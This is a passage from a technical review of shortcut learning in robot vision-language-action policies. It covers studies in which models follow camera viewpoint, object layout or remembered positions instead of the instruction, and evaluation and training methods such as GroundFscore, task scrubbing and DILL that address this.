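The colour chosen in step 2 has to stay the same for the whole episode. The formal definition allows c to change at every time step, but changing the cube's colour halfway through a lift would make it a different experiment. The designer should also report the number of counterexamples. Lift training lasts up to a million steps, with at most 300 per episode. If training and every episode run to these limits, there are about 3,300 episodes, of which about 67 break the link at p = 0.98 and about 17 at p = 0.995.

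The same recipe works for Stack, where p would be the probability that the cube and plate are on the same side. In Door, the handle's height and the door's distance could vary continuously. The designer could then set their correlation coefficient ρ instead, using standardised values:

height = ρ · distance + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

Later studies have varied related quantities, though none of the following gives this curve. In *BECAUSE*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024) reused Lift with a correlation between colour and position that changes at test time. Their agents learned from recorded episodes instead of by acting. When they raised the "spurious level" by adding up to eight times the original number of confounders, their method's lead over a baseline without causal structure grew. Like the extra inputs in the CartPole experiment, this changes the number of misleading variables but not how often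 each one agrees with the right answer.

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a grid world in which the agent must pick up one of three coloured balls. A red box is beside the correct ball, beside a wrong one, or absent. Agents built from decision trees did better than neural networks in all three settings, but these settings are fixed, so they don't show the effect of gradually weakening the link between the box and the correct ball.

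*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) comes closer to a hidden cause with adjustable strength. In one experiment, a hidden process influences both the agent's actions and some irrelevant inputs, and the researchers vary two strengths to get four combinations. Their method has the agent act at random for a while, then keeps only the inputs that respond to its actions. The experiment tests whether the method selects the right inputs, but doesn't test whether a trained policy fails when a link reverses. The method also wouldn't suit tasks that depend on inputs the agent can't affect. In the two-bowl scene, it would discard the written instruction along with the backdrop, because the robot's movements don't change either one.

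No one seems to have released a graded version of the eight tasks themselves. Anyone who wants to build one may have to recreate the environments from their descriptions, since Ding and colleagues' project page still lists the code as "coming soon".

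## Do robot policies follow the camera view instead of the instruction?

A robot policy can do well in training without using its written instruction if an irrelevant detail of the image identifies the task. Xing and colleagues used camera viewpoint as such a cue in the LIBERO simulator. They linked viewpoint to task in every training example, but varied how widely the viewpoints ranged and how far apart they were. This lets them observe more gradual changes than an experiment that only reverses a perfect link.

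The researchers used ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's task sets. In each, a robot arm has to pick up a bowl and put it on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, for example in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. The researchers removed a second bowl from the original scenes, so a policy can find the remaining one either by looking at it or by using the instruction. The camera viewpoint also indicates the bowl's position, but only in training.

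Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. Choose two groups of tasks, A and B, with one to five bowl positions each.
2. Give each group its own range of camera angles, within an arc from −10° to 90°.
3. Take LIBERO's 50 demonstrations of each task and show each one from four random angles in the group's range, which makes 200 demonstrations per task.
4. Train one policy on both groups together.
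5. Run a crossed test, with group A's positions seen from group B's angles and the reverse.

In the crossed test, a policy that relies on the viewpoint reaches for a place where there is no bowl.

The researchers varied the width of the angle ranges, the distance between their centres, the number of positions per group, and whether the two groups' positions were mixed together or on separate parts of the table. They kept the centres fixed when varying the width, and kept the ranges narrow and equally wide when varying the distance.

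They trained two models from scratch: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction, and MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters. They also fine-tuned π0, a larger VLA already trained on large robot datasets, to see whether such pretraining prevents the shortcut.

### What reduced the shortcut, and what made it worse

Wider ranges of camera angles and shorter distances between them reduced shortcut learning in all three models, so π0 still learned shortcuts despite its pretraining. More bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy has trouble identifying which image features matter without an instruction.

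With the least favourable data, the models relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the crossed test. As the data improved, they first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to complete the task.

Under the researchers' formula, normalised mutual information falls as variety within each group rises, which fits the benefit of wider ranges and more positions. But the formula does not explain why the distance between ranges matters, because the viewpoint carries the same information about the group whether two non-overlapping ranges are 10° or 60° apart.

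Xing and colleagues explain the effect of distance with a linear model. Suppose the correct action is y = +1 or −1, the position is u = y, and the viewpoint in training is v = t·y, where t grows with the distance between the two ranges. The model predicts the action as w₁u + w₂v, with both weights starting at zero. Their analysis shows that the first training step changes each weight in proportion to that input's covariance with the action, so the viewpoint's weight grows t times as fast as the position's. In this example, training to the end gives

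w₁ = 1 / (1 + t²) and w₂ = t / (1 + t²)

In a crossed test with u = 1 and v = −t, where the correct answer is +1, the prediction is

(1 − t²) / (1 + t²)

For t = 0.5 this is 0.6, so the model follows the position. For t = 2 it is −0.6, so the model follows the viewpoint, even though both inputs predicted the action perfectly in training. The distance between the ranges therefore acts like availability in the image experiments. A real network has to extract position and viewpoint from pixels, so the example shows only why distance could matter.

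The crossed test may also have become easier as the data improved, which could explain some of the improvement in success. Widening group A's range while the test angle stays fixed can bring the training angles closer to the test angle. In the distance experiment, the researchers took test angles from the edge of the other group's range, so bringing the ranges together could also have made the test views more familiar. Adding positions also added data, since every task had 200 demonstrations.

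MiniVLA had some success in the crossed test when its training data contained two viewpoints, but none when the data contained ten, each assigned to a different task. The researchers used the same positions and viewpoints for both tests. If each of the two original viewpoints covered five tasks, knowing the viewpoint narrowed the bowl's possible positions from ten to five, and the normalised mutual information was about 0.46. With one viewpoint per task, it rose to 1.

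People watched videos and scored the degree of shortcut learning on the three-level scale described earlier. The researchers used different settings for each model, choosing angles near the point where its behaviour changed. The curves therefore show what affects each model, but not which model is most prone to the shortcut.

### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

A policy without language can come close to the lowest possible training loss whenever the image nearly determines the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a bound on the difference. Write o for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The lowest average loss a policy can reach with the instruction is H(a | o, ℓ), the uncertainty about the action that remains once both inputs are known. Without the instruction, it is H(a | o). The difference between the two is the information that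 the instruction adds about the action:

H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | o)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action adds about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

If the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, H(ℓ | o), is at most ε, then

H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(a | o) ≤ H(a | o, ℓ) + ε

The best policy without language therefore does at most ε worse than the best policy with it. In the two-bowl scene, ε is the leftover uncertainty H(p) described earlier.

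Xu and colleagues argue that ε is small in most robot datasets because one instruction covers a whole demonstration with many images, and most of those images show what the robot is doing. This can happen even without a planted cue. Suppose the backdrop in the two-bowl scene is random and each demonstration has 100 frames. In the first ten frames, the arm could be heading for either bowl, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the instruction. In the other 90, the arm's position shows which bowl it is approaching, so there is none. The average is 0.1 bits per frame. A policy without language would therefore have a training loss at most 0.1 bits per frame higher than one with language, but it would reach for the wrong bowl half the time.

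The bound shows that a policy would lose little by ignoring the instruction, but not that it will ignore it. Xu and colleagues add that the policy without language is simpler, so training from random weights should tend towards it. This argument is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

LIBERO's task sets allow a rough test of this question because they differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, so the first image doesn't show which one the robot should do. In LIBERO-Object, the arrangement of objects indicates the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, over 21,350 episodes. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another task in the same scene, the policy followed the new instruction where the instruction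 was the only cue, but ignored it where the layout predicted the task.

They also trained a single policy on all four of LIBERO's main task sets and gave it unreadable instructions. It succeeded in 10% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, the score expected from a policy that always does the same one of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 82% to 86% on LIBERO-Spatial and 100% on LIBERO-Object. The same network therefore needed the instruction on LIBERO-Goal but not on LIBERO-Object, as the bound would suggest. A perfect score on LIBERO-Object is thus no evidence that a policy uses language.

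*LangForce* (2026) similarly attributes what it calls a "vision shortcut" to training data in which the image almost determines the goal.

### Different models trained on the same demonstrations

Gerigk and colleagues repeated the viewpoint experiment on more models to test whether the data alone determines if a policy uses the instruction. If it does, every model trained on the same demonstrations should behave alike. They used two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and tested three distances between the viewpoints. They counted shortcuts with their gripper rule, so the results don't depend on human scoring.

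Several policies were variants of SmolVLA in which the researchers replaced the vision-language model or reset the action expert (the part of the network that produces movements) to random weights. The table shows averages over three training runs with the two viewpoints furthest apart.

| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
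| SmolVLA, action expert reset | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, earlier vision-language model | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5, the successor to π0 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version raised the shortcut rate from 0% to 45% with the same demonstrations. Replacing it with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, led to the highest shortcut rate. Qwen2.5-VL also led to a high rate, although it had the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks. Neither the size nor the general ability of the vision-language model predicted which policies would follow the instruction.

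Pretraining the action expert also matters. In the coloured-mat experiment, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, while the version with a reset action expert had a rate of 100% with the same vision-language model. The evidence from the viewpoint experiment is less clear. Gerigk and colleagues write that the reset version showed no shortcut behaviour, but their table lists a shortcut rate of 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With three runs, those figures would fit two runs near zero and one near 50%.

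As in the mat experiment, SmolVLA avoided the wrong task in the crossed test but rarely completed the right one. Several variants also performed poorly on the familiar pairings, which makes their shortcut rates harder to compare with those of the more capable π0.

### Measuring the shortcut inside the network

Running a robot policy through hundreds of episodes takes time, so Gerigk and colleagues looked for a sign of the shortcut in the network's internal activity. Their measure, the action margin, compares a crossed scene with the two familiar ones. For each scene they record the activity in the last layer at the positions that produce the robot's movements, and average it into one list of numbers, h. They also compute two reference points. One, c_task, comes from the familiar scenes with the same instruction as the crossed scene, and the other, c_cue, comes from those with the same visual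 cue. The margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two points. The margin is −1 if the crossed scene produces the same activity as the familiar scene with its instruction, and +1 if it produces the same activity as the familiar scene with its cue. If the reference points are 10 units apart and h is 8 units from the task point and 3 from the cue point, the margin is (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5, which suggests that the policy will follow the cue.

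The researchers used only the first image of each episode, before different movements could make the images differ. They calculated the margin for seven policies at three viewpoint distances. Across these 21 combinations, the margin's rank correlation with the shortcut rate was 0.83 (Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely). This is strong evidence that the margin tracks the shortcut in this experiment. The p-value, about one in seven million, is harder to take literally because each policy appears three times. An experimenter can use the margin only if they know the cue and can build crossed scenes.

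The margin can also show where in the network the cue takes effect. A VLA processes its input as tokens, small units such as image patches and pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the tokens for the robot's actions take in information from other tokens. Gerigk and colleagues blocked attention to one source in one layer at a time. The sources were the image, the instruction, the robot's own state and the other action tokens. If blocking the image lowered the margin, for example, attention to the image had been pushing the policy towards the cue.

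They did this for π0, SmolVLA and the SmolVLA variant with the earlier vision-language model. In all three, the image pushed the action tokens towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In the other two models, which were more prone to the shortcut, the later correction was weak or even went in the wrong direction. SmolVLA therefore takes in the viewpoint cue as the others do, but the cue doesn't determine where the arm goes.

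These results measure changes in the margin, not in the robot's movements, and blocking a single layer may miss information that reaches the action tokens through another. Still, they suggested where to intervene, and Gerigk and colleagues went on to develop task scrubbing, a training method that makes the image less consistently predictive of the task.

### Object positions, colours and counts

A camera angle is irrelevant to a pick-up task, but many of the cues that mislead VLAs are things the robot needs to look at. In the coffee-making task from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, GR00T-N1.6 treated the word "red" as a command to move down. Another VLA, Being-H0.5, tended to grasp whichever object was at the top. It chose correctly in every trial with the instruction "top" but in only 30% with "bottom". With colour instructions, it scored 95%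 for "red", when the red object was at the top, and 45% for "blue".

π0.5 was closer to guessing on the same task, with scores between 35% and 70%, and it often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the word "red" pushed it downwards while the sight of the red object pushed it upwards, so the two movements cancelled out. They didn't test this explanation directly.

In another of their tasks, the policies used the number of objects as the cue. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the demonstrator always packed one burger before the fries, so one burger was always left when it was time to pack the fries. When the researchers started an episode with a single burger, the policies skipped it and went straight to the fries. The number of burgers is useful for tracking progress, but the policies relied on it instead of on what they had already done.

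Several studies keep the scene and change only the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) asked for a different object visible in the same scene, and every policy tested still mostly picked up the original target. Changing the instruction did affect the policies' performance and the actions predicted partway through the network, but the instruction contributed only weakly to the final action. *LA4VLA* (2026) instead keeps the instruction and replaces the image. With an unrelated image, opposite instructions no longer led to clearly separate movements, and a conflicting image could pull the movement away from what the instruction asked for. An unrelated image is also unfamiliar, however, so the first of these results might partly reflect a general disruption of the policy.

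LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark built on LIBERO, has a Position test that swaps the target with another object and keeps the instruction, and a Task test that keeps the scene but changes the instruction to ask for a different object. Xu and colleagues report that π0 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes on the original LIBERO and in none on either test. π0.5 scored 96.9% on the original tasks and between 17% and 38% on three of the sets in the Position test, but at most 1% on any set in the Task test. These success rates don't show where the arm went when it failed.

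### When the instruction overrides the camera

If an arm goes to where an object used to be, the policy may be following the scene or using the object's name to recall a place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by recording where the gripper first closed in the two LIBERO-PRO tests.

| What the policy follows | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, new object requested |
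|---|---|---|
| The scene | Old target's training place | Old target's place |
| A place recalled from the instruction | Old target's training place | New target's training place |
| The named object in the image | Old target's new place | New target's current place |

Requesting a different object can distinguish the first two rows if that object was somewhere else when it was the target in training. Moving the target can't, because the arm goes to the same place in both cases.

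Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks. When they moved the target object, five of the six closed the gripper almost exclusively at its old position. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. When they changed the instruction instead, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the original target, as a policy that follows the scene would. π0, π0-FAST (a version that encodes actions differently) and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to the position where the newly requested object had stood in training. In this second group, the instruction affected where the arm went, but the arm went to a remembered position instead of the object in view. The researchers call this an instruction shortcut.

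This contrasts with *Encoded but Not in Control*, where every policy mostly went for the scene's original target. Different policies or scenes might explain the disagreement. In the viewpoint experiment, SmolVLA never took the shortcut and π0 almost always did, whereas here SmolVLA followed the scene and π0 responded to the instruction. A model's resistance to one cue therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle another.

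A policy that follows the camera view instead of the instruction may no longer be able to find the named object in the image. Zhang and colleagues measured where in the image the attention from the object's name falls. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the bottle. All three policies contain the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention does follow the bottle before robot training. The policies already differed after general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

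Attention to an object doesn't prove that the policy uses the object's position, so the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the action in π0.5. In one route, image tokens take in information from the instruction, and action tokens then read the image tokens. In the other, action tokens read the instruction directly. The researchers excluded grasps that the policy could have aimed at a location remembered from another task, which left 29 of the 42 reaches to the moved object. Blocking the image route lowered the count to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

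The drop to zero could reflect general damage to the policy, because earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that interfering with the exchange between image and instruction can badly hurt performance even on familiar tasks. The rise to 64 is better evidence, because damage alone would be unlikely to help the arm find a moved object. With the direct route blocked, the policy also still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes in the original scenes. π0.5 appears able to use the object's current position, but the direct route often sends the arm to the old one.

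In the original scenes, the policy gets the same location whether it finds the object in the image or infers the location from the object's name, so training gives it little reason to prefer one method. A designer could avoid this by moving each object between demonstrations, so that its name no longer predicts its location. The entropy bound does not capture this shortcut, because the policy here does use the instruction. The policy neglects the object's position in the image, and this does little harm to training performance when the instruction already reveals the position.

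How far the object moves also matters. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached all targets that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. π0 reached 42.5% of the targets that had moved less than 20 cm and none of the others. The researchers suggest that the instruction may send the arm towards a familiar place, and the camera then only helps correct small errors. A crossed test that moves objects by only a few centimetres could therefore miss the shortcut.

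The exact scores on LIBERO-PRO are less certain than the pattern of movements. In the Task test, Zhang and colleagues found average success rates of 29.6% for π0.5 and 24.7% for π0 over three sets of tasks. Xu and colleagues found 1% or less for both policies on the same sets. The two teams may have used different trained versions or test settings, but the gap is large enough that comparing policies using scores from separate papers is risky.

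## How can a benchmark tell a real repair from a policy that ignores its input?

A robot policy with its camera removed will pass any test that checks only whether the camera image misleads it, but it also loses the useful information in the image.

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical two-armed robot to put a named object into a named container, using one camera on a post and one on each wrist. When an irrelevant object was close to the wrist camera, the policy went for it in 68% of trials. A policy trained without the wrist cameras did so in 12%. However, when the instruction named the object close to the camera, the policy without wrist cameras selected it less often than the policy with them (48% of trials versus 88%), and it also succeeded less often on the ordinary task (26% versus 42%).

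### Two kinds of edit

A benchmark can catch a policy that ignores its input by including two kinds of edit. A null edit changes the input but not the correct action, while a causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount. In the two-bowl scene, repainting the backdrop is a null edit and changing "left" to "right" in the instruction is a causal edit. A policy that ignores its input passes the null edit but fails the causal one.

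Liu and colleagues combine the two in a measure called GroundFscore. Write π(o) for the policy's action on the original input, π(e(o)) for its action after an edit e, a* for the expert's original action and Δa* for the change that a causal edit requires. Then

R = average over null edits of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖

S = average over causal edits of ⟨π(e(o)) − π(o), Δa*⟩ / ‖Δa*‖²

R measures how much the policy moves when it shouldn't. S is the share of the required change that the policy makes. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1, the score is the harmonic mean of stability, 1 − R, and responsiveness, S:

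GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

Suppose the bowls are at −1 and +1, and a policy's action is 0.8 times the side named in the instruction plus 0.2 times the side the backdrop suggests. Repainting the backdrop moves the action by 0.4, so R = 0.4. Changing the instruction moves it by 1.6 of the required 2, so S = 0.8, and the score is about 0.69. In a crossed scene the arm would still head for the named side, so the policy's shortcut rate would probably be zero. The score therefore reflects the backdrop's effect on the action even when the arm still goes to the correct side. A policy that ignores both the backdrop and the instruction has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores 0.

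The score S measures only movement in the required direction, so a policy that moves the right distance towards a new target but also swerves sideways still gets S = 1.

Liu and colleagues computed the score on 100 held-out scenes, with separate edits for vision, language and the robot's own motion. They took each Δa* from two expert recordings that began in the same state. People controlled the arms, so part of the difference comes from ordinary variation in human movement. A scripted expert in a simulator would give a cleaner value.

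### Breaking three shortcuts in the training data

The PerturBot training method targets three failures. The policy may reach for a distractor, perform the usual action on an object when the instruction specifies a different action, or lift the gripper after it has closed on nothing. The last failure is especially hard to learn to avoid from successful demonstrations, because in those the gripper always lifts after it closes.

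The method changes the training data in three ways:

- An image editor adds distractors to the wrist-camera images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action stays correct.
- A vision-language model writes detailed captions that specify the object, its position and the operation.
- People record 400 short episodes of random motion and failed attempts. The researchers cut these into segments and label each with what the arm actually did.

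Each figure in the table comes from 50 trials.

| Policy | Took the distractor | Took the object when named | Lifted after a secure grasp | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68% | 88% | 94% | 82% |
| No wrist cameras | 12% | 48% | 90% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% | 92% | 24% |

PerturBot and the policy without wrist cameras differ much more on the named-object test than on the distractor test, where their results are close and the difference could be due to chance. PerturBot does as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the named-object test. It succeeded 84% of the time on the ordinary task, twice the baseline rate.

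Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations lowered the distractor rate only from 68% to 66%, so extra data alone had little effect. Adding distractors anywhere in the wrist image, including in the gripper's path, lowered the rate to 50%, but success on the ordinary task was 40%, slightly below the baseline. With the same number of distractors kept out of the gripper's path, the distractor rate was 36% and success on the ordinary task was 52%. A distractor in the gripper's path makes the recorded movement wrong, so the policy learns from bad examples.

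In UrbanCars, suppressing one cue increased reliance on another, but that did not happen here. The added distractors alone left the rate of lifting after an empty grasp almost unchanged, at 80%, and the random and failed motions alone left the distractor rate at 64%.

Placing objects in containers involves only one operation, so the researchers used the RoboTwin simulator to test instructions with changed verbs. They paired tasks that start from the same scene, such as pressing a stapler and moving it, and replaced the instruction for the scene's usual task with the instruction for the other task. After ordinary fine-tuning, the policy followed the new instruction in 36% of trials and performed the usual task in 52%. With PerturBot, the figures were 71% and 19%.

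### Does the score predict failures?

GroundFscore needs no robot trials, so it is useful only if it predicts how such trials would turn out. Liu and colleagues compared it with failure rates on tests that target the shortcuts, using 36 policies trained under twelve conditions. The table gives rank correlations with the absence of failures, so higher is better.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
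|---|---|---|
| GroundFscore | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.86 |
| Stability alone, 1 − R | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Responsiveness alone, S | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Success on the ordinary task | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.60 |

The combined score predicted failures better than either part. Ranking by stability alone also placed the policy without wrist cameras above ordinary fine-tuning, an ordering that Liu and colleagues treat as a mistake.

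Whether it is a mistake to rank the policy without wrist cameras above ordinary fine-tuning depends on which failures count. If the failure rate is the average of the distractor and empty-grasp rates, that policy fails in 50% of trials and ordinary fine-tuning in 75%, so the ranking would be correct. That average leaves out failures to take a named object. On the same definition, the published averages for the twelve conditions give a rank correlation of about 0.72 for GroundFscore, averaged over its three families of edits, and 0.68 for ordinary task success. This gap is much smaller than the one in the table. Variation between training runs might account for the difference, but the score's advantage over task success is less certain than the reported intervals suggest. Because the score is meant to measure both kinds of failure, counting both would test it better.

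### Reversing a classifier's gradient

Task scrubbing, the method that Gerigk and colleagues developed, leaves the demonstrations as they are and changes the training objective. A small classifier receives the average of the policy's visual tokens and tries to predict which task the robot is doing. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error as usual. Before its gradient reaches the visual part of the policy, however, the training program reverses the gradient's sign, so the visual part learns to increase that error. The features that reveal the task keep changing during training, and the instruction becomes a more dependable guide.

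The method doesn't erase the cue. After training, a new linear classifier could still identify the task from the visual features.

The table shows success before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. The LIBERO tests use the viewpoint set-up described earlier, with the two viewpoints furthest apart, and the RoboTwin tests use the coloured mats.

| Simulator | Policy | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Familiar success |
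|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| LIBERO | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 5% → 86% | 0% → 0% | 98% → 95% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA, action expert reset | 0% → 45% | 100% → 0% | 95% → 50% |
| RoboTwin | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

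SmolVLA failed crossed tests without taking the shortcut, and scrubbing fixed most of those failures. The visual cue had probably been disrupting the policy without making it follow the cue instead of the instruction.

The familiar and crossed tests together form a paired test, because each background appears with both instructions. A policy that always used the same mat would succeed in at most half of the episodes. After scrubbing, SmolVLA averages about 90% over the four combinations in RoboTwin, so it uses the instruction. The version with the reset action expert averages 47.5% before and after scrubbing. Its shortcut rate fell to zero, but it lost as many successes on the familiar combinations as it gained on the crossed ones. The average for π0.5 in RoboTwin also stayed at about 48%, so the shortcut rate alone would make both repairs look better than they are.

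Gerigk and colleagues also directly penalised the policy's attention to the image. This raised the language share above 90% in every model they tested. The language share is their measure of how strongly the instruction influences the policy's internal activity relative to the visual cue. Yet in LIBERO, π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68% and succeeded in only 3% of crossed episodes. A high language share therefore doesn't guarantee that the arm will follow the instruction.

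### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train the policy to predict a description of the near future that leaves out how the scene looks. Their method, DILL, works as follows:

1. Take short clips of robot movement and alter their appearance, for example by changing the viewpoint, background, lighting or image noise.
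2. Train a task encoder to give similar outputs for the same clip with different appearances.
3. Train an appearance encoder to give similar outputs for different clips with the same alteration.
4. Penalise statistical overlap between the two encoders' outputs.
5. Train the policy to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames, and to keep its description of the current image separate from the appearance encoder's output.

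The policy chooses its action from the predicted future and the description of the present. The robot doesn't need either encoder after training.

For the crossed test, the researchers used Xing and colleagues' viewpoint experiment. It had two groups of five tasks, one with viewpoints of 10° to 25° and the other with viewpoints of 55° to 70°.

| Policy | Familiar success | Crossed success | Shortcut degree |
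|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary training with DILL's augmented data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicting a future that still includes appearance | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that policy trained on the same altered images as DILL. Those images barely helped it in the crossed test, so DILL's gain there must come from how it uses them. On the familiar views, DILL scores 16 points lower than ordinary training on the same data. The loss looks like only two points if DILL is compared with ordinary training without the altered images.

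The version without future prediction had an even lower shortcut degree, so future prediction was not what removed the shortcut, though it did help the policy on familiar views. On a physical arm, training always showed red targets from the left and blue ones from the right. Both versions avoided the shortcut completely and succeeded in about 80% of crossed trials.

Kim and colleagues also tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes and instructions. Under four kinds of visual change, all null edits, DILL's average success was 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for ordinary training with the same augmented data. On altered instructions, however, its success fell from 81.6% to 2.9%. Kim and colleagues report no same-data control for this test, so it is unclear whether DILL caused the drop or the underlying policy already had this weakness.

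A policy that ignored the instruction would probably have scored higher, because the layout identifies the task in some of LIBERO's task sets. The low score therefore suggests that DILL responds incorrectly to the new wording, not that it ignores language. By the same reasoning, OpenVLA-OFT's 70.5% on this test isn't good evidence that it understands reworded instructions. Showing that would require an instruction for a different task.

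Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background can be irrelevant in one task and useful in another, so training a policy to ignore it everywhere can remove information the policy needs.

### Erasing the object and comparing

Policy Contrastive Decoding, from Wu and colleagues, needs no retraining. At each step, a program finds the objects named in the instruction, erases them from the image and fills in the gap. The policy then processes both the original image o and the erased image ô, and the program combines the two sets of action probabilities:

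π*(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · (π(a | o) / π(a | ô))^α

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. The ratio is large for actions that the policy is more likely to take when the objects are visible.

Suppose a policy in the two-bowl scene should go left, but the backdrop biases it toward the right, so it gives "left" a probability of 0.4. Erasing the bowls lowers that probability to 0.2. At α = 1, the new weights are 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8 for left and 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 for right. Normalizing them gives "left" a probability of 0.64. The correction strengthens the evidence from the bowls enough to outweigh the backdrop. If the policy relied on the backdrop alone, erasing the bowls would change nothing, the ratio would be 1 and the policy would still go right. The method can therefore strengthen a policy's use of the objects, but it can't make a policy use objects it ignores.

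On nine tasks in the SIMPLER simulator, average success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for a policy called Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. The extra processing raised the time per step from 0.66 to 1.09 seconds for π0 and roughly doubled it for the other two.

These tests contain no planted correlation and no crossed combinations, so they don't measure a shortcut directly. The closest test required OpenVLA to pick up a can. The correction raised success from 25% to 40% without added distractors, and from 14% to 36% with many. Most of the benefit was present without distractors, and may come from greater attention to the object in general. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected policy responds properly when the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The viewpoint test would be a natural next step because it would show whether the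 method helps policies that rely completely on the cue.

### Mixing real and synthetic data

Generated images can easily break a correlation, but they can also spoil the examples. Suppose backdrop and instruction are perfectly linked in the real demonstrations of the two-bowl scene, and a generator produces copies with random backdrops. If synthetic examples make up a share λ of the mixture, the agreement rate is 1 − λ/2. If the generator also shifts or blurs the bowl in a share e of its images while the recorded action stays the same, then a share λe of all training examples pair an image with the wrong movement.

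With e = 0.1, a mixture that is 20% synthetic has 10% counterexamples and 2% wrong actions, while one that is 80% synthetic has 40% counterexamples and 8% wrong actions. If the first few counterexamples provide most of the benefit, as they seem to in CoinRun, raising the synthetic share from 20% to 80% may do more harm through the added wrong actions than good through the added counterexamples.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, treat the choice of λ as a constrained problem. They look for the mixture with the best performance in unfamiliar conditions, on condition that performance in familiar ones falls by no more than a small amount ε:

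maximise P_unfamiliar(λ) subject to P_familiar(λ) ≥ P_familiar(0) − ε

Solving this directly would mean training a policy for each mixture and testing it in the unfamiliar conditions. Their method, CIFT, instead uses a number that a program can compute before training. A pretrained network turns each example into a list of features f, and w₁ is the direction in which those features vary most. The number is the ratio of the mean to the spread along that direction:

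SNR(λ) = |mean of fᵀw₁| / standard deviation of fᵀw₁

As λ grows, the ratio can rise, fall to a low point and then change again. Tong and colleagues call the low point the "Decoherence Point" and choose the mixture with the highest ratio among those with a smaller λ. But the ratio depends only on the observations, so shuffling all the recorded actions would leave it unchanged, even though the data would then be useless for training.

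They check the choice with a Robustness Score, based on the squared error between the policy's actions and the recorded ones:

RS = 100 · max(0, 1 − E_unfamiliar(λ) / E_unfamiliar(0)) · E_familiar(0) / E_familiar(λ)

The last factor lowers the score if the policy gets worse in familiar conditions, but it doesn't reduce the score to zero for a policy that ignores its input. Suppose a policy trained on real data alone has an error of 1 in familiar conditions and 10 in unfamiliar ones, while another policy always produces the same average action and has an error of 4 in both. The second policy scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 15, which looks like a modest improvement, whereas its GroundFscore would be 0.

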